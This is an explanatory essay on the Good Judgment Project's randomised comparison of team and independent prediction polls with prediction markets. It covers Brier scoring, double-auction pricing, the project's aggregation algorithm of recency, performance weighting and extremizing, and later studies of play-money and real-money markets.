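# Prediction polls versus prediction markets in the Good Judgment Project

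## Two ways to get a probability from a crowd

The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers between 2011 and 2015 to estimate the probabilities of world events such as elections, border clashes and the fall of leaders. The team compared two ways of combining many people's judgments into one probability. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on the event, and observers read the price as a probability. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, reported that market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts, but that polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once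 the researchers combined the forecasts statistically. Economists had mostly expected the market to be more accurate.

### The tournament

The project competed in a contest run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many analysts. It funded five groups, gave them the same questions, and let each find its own forecasters and methods. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists two universities (George Mason and Berkeley), two companies and the Draper Laboratory as lead contractors, so *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) is a little loose in describing the five as university groups.

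The questions came from the intelligence agencies. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) mentions questions about the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) counts 482 questions that resolved over four seasons of about nine months each. The median question stayed open for 82 days, long enough for a forecast to become outdated.

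Every day the groups sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator. The Good Judgment Project won. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, puts its lead after two years at about 70% over a benchmark, the unweighted average of a group of forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues give 60% over the unweighted average of the project's own control group and 40% over the other teams. The percentages vary with the benchmark, but nobody disputes the ranking. For comparing markets and polls, the project's experimental design matters more than its win. The team randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to find out what made forecasts better.

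### One question, asked both ways

One question from the tournament's third season was "Will China seize control of the Second Thomas Shoal before 1 January 2014?" The Philippines holds the shoal, a reef in the South China Sea.

In a prediction poll, each forecaster reads the question and enters a probability, say 10%, which she can change at any time. A rule such as a simple average combines the forecasts into one probability for the whole crowd. After the question's deadline, each forecaster gets a score for accuracy. An opinion poll, by contrast, asks people what they want or how they mean to vote. The project ran independent polls, in which people worked alone, and team polls, in which groups of up to about 15 could share information and argue.

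In a prediction market, the same question becomes a contract. The project's contracts paid $100 in play money if the event happened and nothing if it did not. Suppose a contract trades at $60. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects the contract to pay $70 on average, so they expect to gain $10 by buying it. Someone who thinks the event is 50% likely expects to gain $10 by selling. Only someone whose estimate is exactly 60% has no reason to trade, which is why people read a $60 price as a 60% probability.

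Reading a market price as a probability assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average payoff and not how much it might vary. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) consider this assumption reasonable when the stakes are small. It can fail when the event affects the traders' own finances. For example, a shipping firm might pay $65 for a contract it thinks is worth $60, as a kind of insurance. Play money removes this motive because it can't cover real losses.

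Where does the price come from? In the season that included the shoal question, the project ran a continuous double auction, the usual design. Traders post orders to buy or sell at a stated price, and a trade occurs as soon as a buyer's limit meets or exceeds a seller's. Roughgarden (2016), in lecture notes titled *Prediction Markets*, works through an example, which looks like this with the prices scaled to a $100 contract:

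| Order | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Buy 10 at up to $50 | No seller yet, so the order waits |
| 2. Buy 5 at up to $60 | Waits |
| 3. Sell 10 at $70 or more | Neither buyer will pay $70, so it waits |
| 4. Sell 10 at $50 or more | 5 go to the second buyer at $60, then 5 to the first buyer at $50 |
| 5. Buy 5 at up to $80 | 5 come from the waiting seller at $70 |

The highest bidder gets priority and the older order sets the price, as at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange for election contracts at the University of Iowa. After the fifth order, the best remaining offer to buy is $50 and the best offer to sell is $70. The $20 gap is the bid-ask spread, and a wide spread is a sign of thin trading.

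In this example, two orders moved the last traded price from $60 to $50 to $70, though traders may have learned nothing new about the event. Such swings are a problem for anyone using prices as forecasts. The project took the last price before midnight, Pacific time, as the market's forecast for the day, so on a question with little trading the forecast could depend on who traded last. Polymarket, a present-day real-money exchange, instead displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, but uses the last traded price when the spread is wider than 10 cents on a $1 contract. Roughgarden points out that, in the extreme case, a double auction with only one trader produces no price, however well informed that trader is, because there is nobody to trade with.

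### Scoring a forecast

The project compared the accuracy of the two systems using the Brier score, which applies to both market prices and stated probabilities. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast for each possible outcome and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

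A forecast of 70% for yes implies 30% for no. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, so 0.5 is the score to expect from someone who knows nothing about a yes/no question. Scores range from 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right to 2 for one who was certain and wrong.

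Squaring the gaps gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. If she reports 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates to 90%, she scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.50. If she hedges to 50%, she also expects 0.50. More generally, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of 2[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²], which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

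When a question stayed open for months, the project computed a score for each day and averaged the daily scores. A forecast carried over until the forecaster changed it, so being right early counted for more than being right in the last week.

The scale needs some care, because many authors halve the score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) does so "by convention", and also flips the sign so that higher is better. On the halved scale the worst possible score is 1 and a constant 50% earns 0.25:

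| Forecast | Event happens (0–2 scale) | Event does not happen (0–2 scale) | Same scores on the 0–1 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.09 and 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.01 and 0.81 |

A score of 0.20 is therefore respectable on the halved scale and very good on the project's. Some later forecasting studies use the halved scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so their scores have to be doubled before they can be compared with the project's. Even then, the questions differ, and easier questions give everyone better scores. A comparison is fair only if the scores cover the same questions over the same days.

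### Why economists expected the market to win

Suppose again that the contract stands at $60, and that one trader has good reason to think the event is 80% likely. Each contract is worth $80 to her on average, so she buys. Her orders use up the cheaper offers to sell, and the price rises. She stops when the price reflects what she knows, because she can no longer profit from it. A trader with evidence that the event is less likely than the price implies will sell, which pushes the price down.

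Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) argue in *Prediction Without Markets* that if a poll of experts regularly beat the market, somebody could make money by trading on the difference between the poll and the price until that difference was gone. Wolfers and Zitzewitz write that in a truly efficient prediction market, no combination of polls or other information can improve on the price. Asking traders what they believe should therefore be a waste of time, because they have already acted on their beliefs. Tetlock told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that in theory markets should "always win".

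The argument does not need every trader to be sensible. *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research* (Berg, Forsythe and colleagues, 2008) describes studies of the Iowa markets in which typical traders were too optimistic about the candidates they liked. Traders who regularly posted the best bids and offers were much less prone to this, and they set the price. A market also pays people to find information and gives more weight to those who stake more, while those who are confident and wrong lose money and have less to stake.

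This only works, though, if someone notices the gap, has enough money to close it, and finds somebody to take the other side of the trade. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought it unlikely that prediction markets are literally efficient. They added that where the accuracy of individual pundits is directly observable, a market may weight different opinions no better than some other method does. A prediction poll that scores its forecasters makes their accuracy observable.

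### Why earlier comparisons could not settle it

By 2011 prediction markets had a good record. Berg and colleagues compared Iowa market prices with opinion polls in 15 national elections, and the market was closer to the result in nine of them. Its average error on election eve was 1.49 percentage points, compared with 1.91 for the polls. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that in the 2003 American football season, prices on two exchanges outperformed all but a dozen of about 3,000 people in an online forecasting contest, and easily beat the contestants' average.

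We can learn little about prediction polls from the election result, because the poll respondents and the Iowa traders answered different questions. Pollsters ask people how they would vote today. The traders bet on how everyone would vote on election day, and they could read the polls before they traded. They were also mostly young, well-educated men with high incomes, not a representative sample of voters.

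Football allows a closer comparison because contestants and gamblers predict the same games. For 2,017 professional games from 2000 to 2007, Goel and colleagues averaged the probabilities that contestants had entered on a website that scored them for accuracy. The Las Vegas betting market outperformed these averages by about 1%. That margin is much smaller than enthusiasm for markets would suggest, but it is hard to interpret because football fans often see betting odds, and their forecasts may partly reflect them. In laboratory experiments by Healy and colleagues (2010), a poll repeated over several rounds did better than a market run as a double auction when the information was complex and there were few traders.

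Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, describe two problems with comparing markets and polls outside experiments. People choose to trade, and those who do may know more, care more or reason better than those who answer a survey, so a market may do well because of who its traders are. Traders also always see other people's opinions, through past prices and open orders, while survey respondents may not.

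The third difficulty is that a market price is not an average of traders' beliefs. It is the price at which buyers and sellers are willing to trade. If nine traders think an event is 50% likely and a tenth, with better information and plenty of money, thinks it is 90% likely, her orders alone may move the price most of the way to $90, while the plain average of the ten beliefs is 54%. When a market beats such an average, the usual comparison cannot show whether people made better judgments in the market or the market just combined ordinary judgments in a better way.

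Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in accuracy to the method rather than the people, as Atanasov explained in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. It doesn't remove two other differences: traders still see prices, and the market still combines their judgments itself. To separate the quality of the judgments from the effect of combining them, an experimenter also has to try different ways of combining the poll forecasts and see how much each one helps.

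## The randomised experiment: design, method of combining forecasts, and results

The Good Judgment Project compared prediction polls with prediction markets in the tournament's second and third seasons. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers 261 questions from those seasons and more than 2,400 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a continuous double auction market, an independent poll or a team poll.

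### Who took part, and what they competed for

The volunteers were not typical members of the public. Atanasov and colleagues describe recruiting them through professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations and word of mouth. Recruits needed a bachelor's degree, and before starting they spent about two hours on psychological and political-knowledge tests and another hour on training. More than 80% were men. Even with random assignment, we can't tell from this experiment how a less educated or less keen crowd would have done.

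Payment did not depend on accuracy. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a $250 gift certificate, and returning participants got another $100. Participants competed for a place among the top 50 on a leaderboard, and the top 2% in each group became superforecasters. Traders rose on the leaderboard by increasing their initial $10,000 in play money, and poll forecasters rose by lowering their Brier scores.

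If a poll forecaster came late to a question, the project filled in the days she had missed with the average score of the active forecasters in her group. If she never answered, it did the same for the whole question. Skipping a question therefore left her with an average score, so she had a reason to answer wherever she expected to do better. This partly meets an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, an early designer of prediction markets, whom Kingsley (2015) quotes in *Prediction as sport* as saying that polls give people little incentive to focus on the questions they know best. Still, poll forecasters could not stake more on a question they felt sure of, as traders could by betting much of their balance on it.

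In the team polls, members entered their own forecasts and did not have to agree. The project scored each team by the median of its members' scores, which gave members a reason to help each other. Traders had less reason to help each other. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues point out in *The Good Judgment Project* (2012) that one trader's gain is another's loss, which discourages open advice.

Atanasov told Penn Today that at the end of each season the researchers moved the new superforecasters into a separate condition and recruited newcomers. This removed the highest earners from the market and the most accurate forecasters from the polls, so the experiment compares the two methods among ordinary participants.

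### From many forecasts to one

The project's algorithm for combining poll forecasts dropped old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the resulting average away from 50%. The researchers re-estimated the settings at the start of each season using data from earlier seasons, so they could not tune the algorithm to the questions they would score it on.

Dana and colleagues published the algorithm's settings for the third season, when they applied it to probabilities that market traders had stated. At any time they kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts. Ungar and colleagues found that too few people might forecast on a given day to use only that day's forecasts. In the first season they had gradually reduced the weight of old forecasts over a few days, which is where the term "temporal decay" comes from.

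For the second step, Dana and colleagues scored each person on the questions that had already resolved and assigned a weight between 0.1 for the worst record and 1 for the best. They then raised the weight to the fourth power, which turns 0.5 into 0.0625 and 0.1 into 0.0001. The best forecaster therefore counted 16 times as much as someone in the middle of the scale, and the worst had almost no influence. People who frequently updated their forecasts also got more weight.

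The last step, extremizing, replaces the weighted average *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *a* sets the strength. If *a* is 1, nothing changes. Dana and colleagues used *a* = 2, which amounts to squaring the odds. An average of 50% stays where it is, and anything else moves towards 0% or 100%.

Suppose only two recent forecasts remain, one of 80% from a person with a weight of 1 and one of 50% from a person with a weight of 0.5. Their unweighted average is 65%. Raising the weights to the fourth power makes them 1 and 0.0625, so the weighted average is (0.8 + 0.0625 × 0.5) / 1.0625, or about 78%. Extremizing then gives 0.78² / (0.78² + 0.22²), or about 93%.

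| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average, 65% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| After weighting, 78% | 0.09 | 1.22 |
| After extremizing, 93% | 0.01 | 1.72 |

Extremizing is risky on any single question. Here, moving the forecast from 78% to 93% improves the Brier score by about 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.50 if it does not. The forecast closer to the true probability scores better on average, so the move improves the average score only if events like this one happen more than about 86% of the time. There must therefore be some reason to expect that frequency when the weighted average is only 78%.

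### Why averages are too cautious

An average of several sensible forecasts can be less confident than their combined evidence justifies. Suppose an event looks 50% likely at first, and two people each find a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their average forecast is 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. Extremizing the average by squaring its odds also gives 94%. But if the two people had read the same newspaper article, 80% would already be right and extremizing would overshoot.

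This is the idea behind what Mellers and colleagues call the partial information framework. Extremizing helps most when a crowd's members together hold a lot of information but have little of it in common.

Ungar and colleagues give another reason. People who know little about a question should stay near 50%, which pulls the average toward 50%. If the uninformed half of a crowd says 50% and the informed half says 90%, the average is 70%. Errors near the ends of the scale are also lopsided. When the best-informed estimate is 90%, other people can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90.

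Ungar and colleagues got much better results by averaging the forecasts and then extremizing the average than by extremizing each person's forecast before averaging. One problem with extremizing first is that a forecast of 0% or 100% corresponds to infinite odds.

Under the framework, independent forecasters should need more extremizing than teams, and Mellers and colleagues report that they did. People working alone draw on different sources, and a large crowd of them holds a lot of information. A team of 15 holds less, and its members have already shared much of it, so their individual forecasts reflect more of what the team knows. Mellers and colleagues call extremizing "completely unnecessary" for teams of superforecasters. That seems a little strong, since in the fourth season Atanasov and colleagues used an *a* of 1.32 for superforecaster teams, compared with 1.5 for ordinary teams.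 With *a* = 1.5, the 78% in the example would rise to 87% instead of 93%.

### Results

The market was more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts in both seasons, but less accurate than the team polls once the researchers applied all three steps.

In Scientific American, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20%. Kingsley, who drew on conversations with Atanasov before the paper came out, gives a similar figure of 12–20%. He also reports that independent polls, in which people worked alone, were "about as good as the markets", and that team polls beat both. Kingsley presumably means independent polls after aggregation, since their plain averages were less accurate than market prices. If so, asking individuals for probabilities and aggregating them well was enough to match the market, but beating it also required teams.

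If a market's average score is 0.20, an error 10–20% lower would be a score of 0.16 to 0.18. This is the difference between always giving 68% to the outcome that occurred and always giving it 70–72%. The gain on a typical question is small, but it adds up for an organisation that asks hundreds of them.

According to Atanasov and colleagues, the team polls' lead over the markets was largest at the start of long questions, when the outcome was months away, and the two methods were roughly level in the last few weeks. Atanasov told Kingsley that prices were noisier ten months before a question resolved, and that the most active 5% of traders, who made half the trades, tended to prefer questions that resolved sooner. Early forecasts leave more time to act, so I think the polls' practical advantage is larger than the average figure suggests.

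Tetlock described the results more cautiously than Atanasov did. He told Penn Today that you can get "just as much" out of a tournament using prediction surveys. In 2014, citing a draft of the paper, Tetlock and colleagues wrote that teams and markets both helped, "roughly equally". *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes polls as "as accurate as" markets. Its co-author Emile Servan-Schreiber had also worked on the comparison. These cautious statements are consistent with Atanasov's stronger claim if they refer to polls in general, because independent polls roughly tied with the market and the stronger claim applies to team polls with full aggregation.

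Dana and colleagues tried extremizing the third-season market prices, and it did not improve them. So although a defender of markets could object that the researchers tuned the polls and left the prices alone, this made little difference, at least for extremizing. Kingsley reports that Hanson has a more general worry that people in a larger system will disagree about which biases need correcting, and that a formula that suits one crowd may not suit another. In a market, anyone who spots a bias can profit by trading against it.

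Sell and colleagues provide some evidence that the method works outside geopolitics. They used much the same algorithm to combine forecasts of disease outbreaks, but kept the latest 30% of forecasts instead of 20%. On 54 questions, the full algorithm scored 0.245, better than every individual forecaster and better than the plain average of everyone's forecasts, which scored 0.331. They did not run a market alongside the poll, so the study can't show which method would have been more accurate.

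### Atanasov's three explanations

In Scientific American, Atanasov gave three reasons for the polls' success. The first is that forecasting skill lasts. After about 20 questions, the project knew enough about a person's accuracy to adjust the weight of her forecasts. A market rewards skill only indirectly, through earnings, and a single large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses.

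Accurate forecasters also tended to update often and in small steps, and the algorithm could use this as a sign of skill before many questions had resolved. In a market, a forecaster who updates this way has no extra influence until doing so has earned her money.

His third reason is that people can misjudge their own expertise. Poll forecasters who rated themselves as experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who gave themselves modest ratings. Ungar and colleagues had similarly found in the first season that weighting people by self-rated expertise brought only a marginal benefit. Such misjudgements need not do much harm in a poll, because the algorithm can ignore self-ratings, but traders must act on their own sense of their expertise when deciding how much to stake. Atanasov reports from later research that traders often misjudge when to bet heavily, which may add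 noise to the price.

This counts against Hanson's complaint about incentives. Letting people stake more where they feel surest helps only if they can tell where they have an advantage. The three reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not vary them separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. They also don't explain why teams did better than people working alone, because the researchers could track skill and updating in both team and individual polls.

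In the first season, Ungar and colleagues ran a condition in which people worked alone but could see their group's forecasts. This improved accuracy by about as much as a prediction market did. Teams, whose members also explained their forecasts to one another, did significantly better. It seems that seeing other people's opinions, as traders do through the price, helps, but less than hearing their reasons. Mellers and colleagues add that team members motivated one another and shared news.

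### The conflicting figure in Tetlock's book

Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* reports the opposite result. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes the passage: teams of ordinary forecasters beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%, and "Prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%." Kokotajlo takes these percentages to mean differences in Brier score.

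The most likely explanation is that the book compares the market with a plain average of the teams' forecasts, while the claim that teams won depends on the full algorithm. Ungar and colleagues found that, in the first season, teams by themselves did worse than the prediction market but gave the best forecasts of all after weighting, decay and extremizing. In *Against prediction markets*, a summary of the book on a discussion forum, D_M_x (2018) also reports that teams often did better than markets if the researchers extremized the teams' forecasts.

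The sizes of the effects also roughly fit this explanation. If the ordinary teams' error is 100, a market that is 20% better has an error of 80. Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's aggregation methods with a gain of about 35% over unweighted averaging, which would cut the teams' error to 65. That is 19% below the market's error and within Atanasov's range. The closeness of the match is probably partly coincidence, because the 35% is not specific to ordinary teams, and teams need less extremizing than independent crowds. It is also unclear from the quoted passage how Tetlock combined the teams' forecasts, so the explanation remains an inference, though I think it is a good one.

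## Stated beliefs against market prices from the same traders

In the randomised experiment, only the traders could see market prices. In the third season, the project also collected both kinds of forecast from the same people. Traders had to state the probability of the event on a scale from 0 to 100 before the website would confirm an order. Dana and colleagues compared these stated beliefs with the prices that the orders produced.

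The market had 535 randomly assigned traders, who saw the six best offers to buy and the six best offers to sell. The comparison covers 113 yes/no questions, open for 102 days on average. It leaves out questions with more than two possible answers, because traders gave a probability only for the answer they were betting on. Traders placed 46,168 orders on the 113 questions. About 37,000 of these led to trades, and the main analysis uses the beliefs traders stated with those orders.

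The leaderboard counted only earnings, so traders could have entered any probability as their belief without hurting their rank. They seem to have mostly answered seriously. A trader who states 45% and then buys at $65 expects to lose $20 a contract, and only 16% of orders implied an expected loss given the trader's stated belief. The share was 13% for new positions and 28% when traders reversed a position, perhaps because some accepted a poor price to lock in a gain. Traders with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.55 among those who traded on at least 25 questions).

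### What each step of aggregation added

Dana and colleagues combined the beliefs with the poll algorithm, adding one step at a time:

| Forecast | Brier score | Change from the step before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average of beliefs | 0.283 | |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 | −0.034 |
| With performance weights | 0.217 | −0.032 |
| Extremized | 0.210 | −0.007 |
| Market price | 0.227 | |

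The market price easily beat the plain average of the traders' stated beliefs. Both came from the same people at the same moments, so the price's lead can't be due to better forecasters joining the market or traders knowing more. The market combined their opinions better than the plain average did. Much of the gap arose because the average gave beliefs from months ago as much weight as beliefs from that morning. Dropping the old beliefs closed about 60% of the gap.

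The traders' combined stated beliefs became more accurate than the market price only after the aggregation gave more weight to traders with good track records. Extremizing improved accuracy little, though the size of the gain from each adjustment depends partly on the order in which they are applied.

The final gap in accuracy between beliefs and prices is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

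Dana and colleagues report that beliefs had a 12% lower Brier score than prices, but the reduction from 0.227 for prices to 0.210 for beliefs is about 7.5%. They also translate the scores into a constant probability on the correct answer, 66.3% for prices and 67.6% for beliefs, which is consistent with 0.227 and 0.210. Their correction notice, posted in 2023 to document a change made in May 2019, replaces only a chart of prices against beliefs. The paper still gives the 12% figure, which is probably a slip.

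### Averaging beliefs and prices

The simple average of the price and the aggregated belief also scored 0.210, and this time the improvement over prices was significant (p = 0.004). The average did better than the price on 85% of the questions.

The extremized beliefs and their average with the price had the same score, but only the average's score differed significantly from the price's. The extremized beliefs alone did much better than the price on some questions and much worse on others, and averaging them with the price made these differences smaller. The reported test statistics imply that the standard error for the average was about half as large.

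Part of the gain comes from averaging. Suppose the price is $60, the aggregated belief is 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20, but a forecast of 70% scores 0.18. Whenever two forecasts differ, their average has a lower Brier score than the mean of their two scores, whatever the outcome. In the experiment, the mean of the two scores was about 0.219, and the combined forecast scored 0.210. This gap implies that beliefs and prices typically differed by about 13 percentage points, so the aggregated beliefs were not just a copy of the price.

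The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that a market price already contains everything its traders know. Dana and colleagues also report that beliefs were clearly more accurate than prices by mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and outcome), but this is weaker evidence because absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

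Asking traders for a belief with every order may be a nuisance, so Dana and colleagues simulated asking less often. When they used beliefs on a random half of the days and the price alone on the others, the combined forecast scored 0.219. When they used beliefs from only the first 30 days of each question, about 30% of the total, it scored 0.218, so beliefs helped more early on.

### When beliefs did better

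In the first half of a question's life, beliefs were more accurate than prices, scoring 0.232 against 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly more accurate, at 0.185 against 0.191. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* had found the same pattern between team polls and the market, but its poll and market forecasters were different people.

Dana and colleagues also ran a regression on 11,251 daily comparisons. It estimates how far the beliefs led, measured as the price's Brier score minus the beliefs' score:

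lead of beliefs = −0.042 + 0.014 × months to resolution + 0.197 × bid-ask spread

The spread is a fraction of the contract's $100 value, so a $10 spread counts as 0.10. With no spread, market prices and stated beliefs perform equally well three months before resolution, when 0.014 times the number of months equals 0.042. Beliefs do better before that point, and prices do better after it.

A wider spread moves the break-even point later, to about seven weeks before resolution with a $10 spread and less than a week before with a $20 spread. The average question was open for only a little over three months, so with no spread the stated beliefs would have been more accurate than prices for just the first week or two. Their large advantage over the whole first half suggests that spreads were often wide, that a few long questions strongly affected the result, or both.

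These dates are rough because the regression assumes a straight line and the effect of the spread is uncertain. Dana and colleagues report a standard error of 0.009 for that effect, which does not fit their test statistic. A value near 0.09 does, and with that value the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The dates are also hard to use in practice, because forecasters know a question's deadline but not how many months remain until it resolves. A question such as "Will Nicolás Maduro vacate the office of President of Venezuela before 1 May 2014?" resolves early if the event happens.

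### Does tied-up money explain the early gap?

One explanation for poor early prices is that people do not want to leave money in a bet that will take months to pay out. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how this reluctance affects prices.

Suppose a contract pays $100 if an event happens and trades at $80, and traders want an expected return of 10% for the wait. A buyer puts up $80 and needs an expected payoff of $88, so she buys only if she thinks the event is more than 88% likely. Someone betting against the event puts up $20 and needs an expected payoff of $22, so he sells only if he thinks the event is less than 78% likely. The wait therefore deters buyers whose beliefs lie between 80% and 88%, but only those sellers whose beliefs lie between 78% and 80%. Losing more buyers than sellers usually lowers the price.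 Below $50 the effect reverses, so prices drift towards $50 from both sides.

Page and Clemen found this bias in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. Events priced at 80% happened about 87% of the time, and events priced at 20% happened about 15% of the time. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a market closed. The project's traders bet only play money, but they also could not use money tied up in a distant bet on other questions.

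Dana and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting the Brier score into parts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster who gives every question a probability equal to the overall frequency of events has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Low calibration error and high discrimination are better.

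| | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half: prices | 0.271 | 0.021 | 0.249 |
| First half: beliefs | 0.232 | 0.014 | 0.283 |
| Second half: prices | 0.185 | 0.019 | 0.334 |
| Second half: beliefs | 0.191 | 0.031 | 0.341 |

Tied-up money does not seem to have pulled early prices towards 50%. Such a pull should mostly affect calibration, but the beliefs' early lead was about 0.034 in discrimination and only 0.007 in calibration. A bias caused by waiting should also shrink as the wait gets shorter, but the calibration error of prices was nearly the same in both halves. Extremizing the prices, which should undo a pull towards 50%, did not help.

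Early prices did have a different bias. They were too high, with events priced between 41% and 50% happening only about a quarter of the time. Dana and colleagues suggest that this is because the contracts pay at once if the event happens, while traders who bet against it have to wait for the deadline. The aggregated beliefs were too high by about as much, so this bias doesn't explain why they did better than the prices. Still, Dana and colleagues report that 50% of the early belief forecasts were in the lowest band, from 0% to 10%, compared with 34% of the prices.

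The calibration figures may understate the upward bias. They match the Brier scores only if half of all outcomes occurred, which suggests that the researchers counted every question twice, once as a forecast of yes and once as a forecast of no. If so, overestimates of yes would partly cancel out underestimates of no.

The table also shows why the price had a small lead in the second half. Beliefs still discriminated slightly better, but their calibration error had more than doubled. The paper says calibration improved for both methods, which contradicts its own figures for beliefs. It does mention slight overconfidence, which probably arose because the algorithm extremized by the same amount throughout. Late in a question, most people have seen the same news, so there is less need to extremize to make up for scattered evidence.

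Tied-up money could also keep informed traders out of questions that take a long time to resolve, which would hurt discrimination in a way the calibration test would not detect. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with language models as traders and compared a four-day wait with a two-year one. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, but it cut the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 75% to 17%. Paying interest on open bets, as the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket now do, raised that share to 62%. Software agents may not behave like volunteers with play money, however.

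### Did the market lose information in unmatched orders?

Another possibility is that early traders knew something but could not find anyone to trade with, so their orders never affected the last traded price. About one order in five went unmatched.

Dana and colleagues added the beliefs attached to these orders to the aggregate, but accuracy did not improve. The extra beliefs were no more useful early in a question than late. So the missing opinions of people whose orders failed do not explain why the market lagged. Many of those people may have traded successfully at other times, so the aggregate may already have included their views.

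Thin trading can still make a price less accurate in ways that this test does not cover, for example by leaving the last traded price days out of date. The regression is consistent with this, since beliefs did better when spreads were wide. Results from a second market are also consistent with it. In the same season, the project ran an LMSR market, where an automated market maker always quotes a price. Atanasov and colleagues found it more accurate than the double auction, most clearly early in a question and on questions with few traders.

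Dana and colleagues conclude that the beliefs contained information that the price did not reflect, but they don't know what it was. This may partly be because an order reveals less than a stated belief. A trader who buys at $60 shows only that she thinks the contract is worth more than $60. If she thinks it is worth $90, her stated belief reveals that at once, while the price will reflect it only if she keeps buying. The correlation between stated beliefs and order prices was 0.66, which is low enough to allow for many such differences.

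### Limits of the comparison

Traders stated their beliefs only when they wanted to trade, and they had just looked at the price, so they could start from the market's estimate and adjust it. The experiment therefore can't show that the same people would have scored 0.210 in a poll without a market.

Trading was also concentrated. The ten most active traders placed about a third of all orders and accounted for 44% of the shares ordered, while the top fifty accounted for 70%. Prices that depend so heavily on a few people might have been noticeably better or worse with a different group of 535 volunteers.

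The volunteers, 70% of whom had some postgraduate training, had no reason to lie about whether China would seize a reef. Employees forecasting whether their own project will finish on time might well have a reason to lie, and a market would at least penalize them for a false answer.

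## Later comparisons: other market designs, selected forecasters and public platforms

The project's market had only a few hundred traders, who bet play money and could trade only when two people's orders matched. A supporter of markets can therefore object that the team polls beat a weak market. Atanasov partly conceded this in Scientific American, writing that nobody knew whether strong real-money incentives and thousands of traders would have made the market more accurate. Later studies address each of these weaknesses, but none of those discussed here randomly assigned people between a prediction poll and a large real-money market.

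### Play money and market size

Of the two exchanges that outpredicted nearly everyone in the 2003 football contest, TradeSports took real bets and NewsFutures used play money, so comparing them helps test whether play money reduces accuracy. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared their prices before 208 games. TradeSports' favourites won 66% of the time and NewsFutures' 67%. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.439 for real money and 0.436 for play money, a difference well within chance. The lead author, Emile Servan-Schreiber, ran NewsFutures.

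The paper suggests that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to do research. But in a play-money market, traders can get rich only by predicting well, so those with the best records have the most influence on the price. A big bettor on a real-money exchange may just be wealthy. By 2003 some NewsFutures traders held up to 20,000 times the starting allowance.

This defence of play money doesn't fit the project's market well. The highest earners left it after each season, so skilled traders had only months to build influence. A longer-running play-money market might have done better against the polls. Football may also be a favourable case for play money, since researchers have found real-money markets significantly more accurate than play-money ones on events outside sport.

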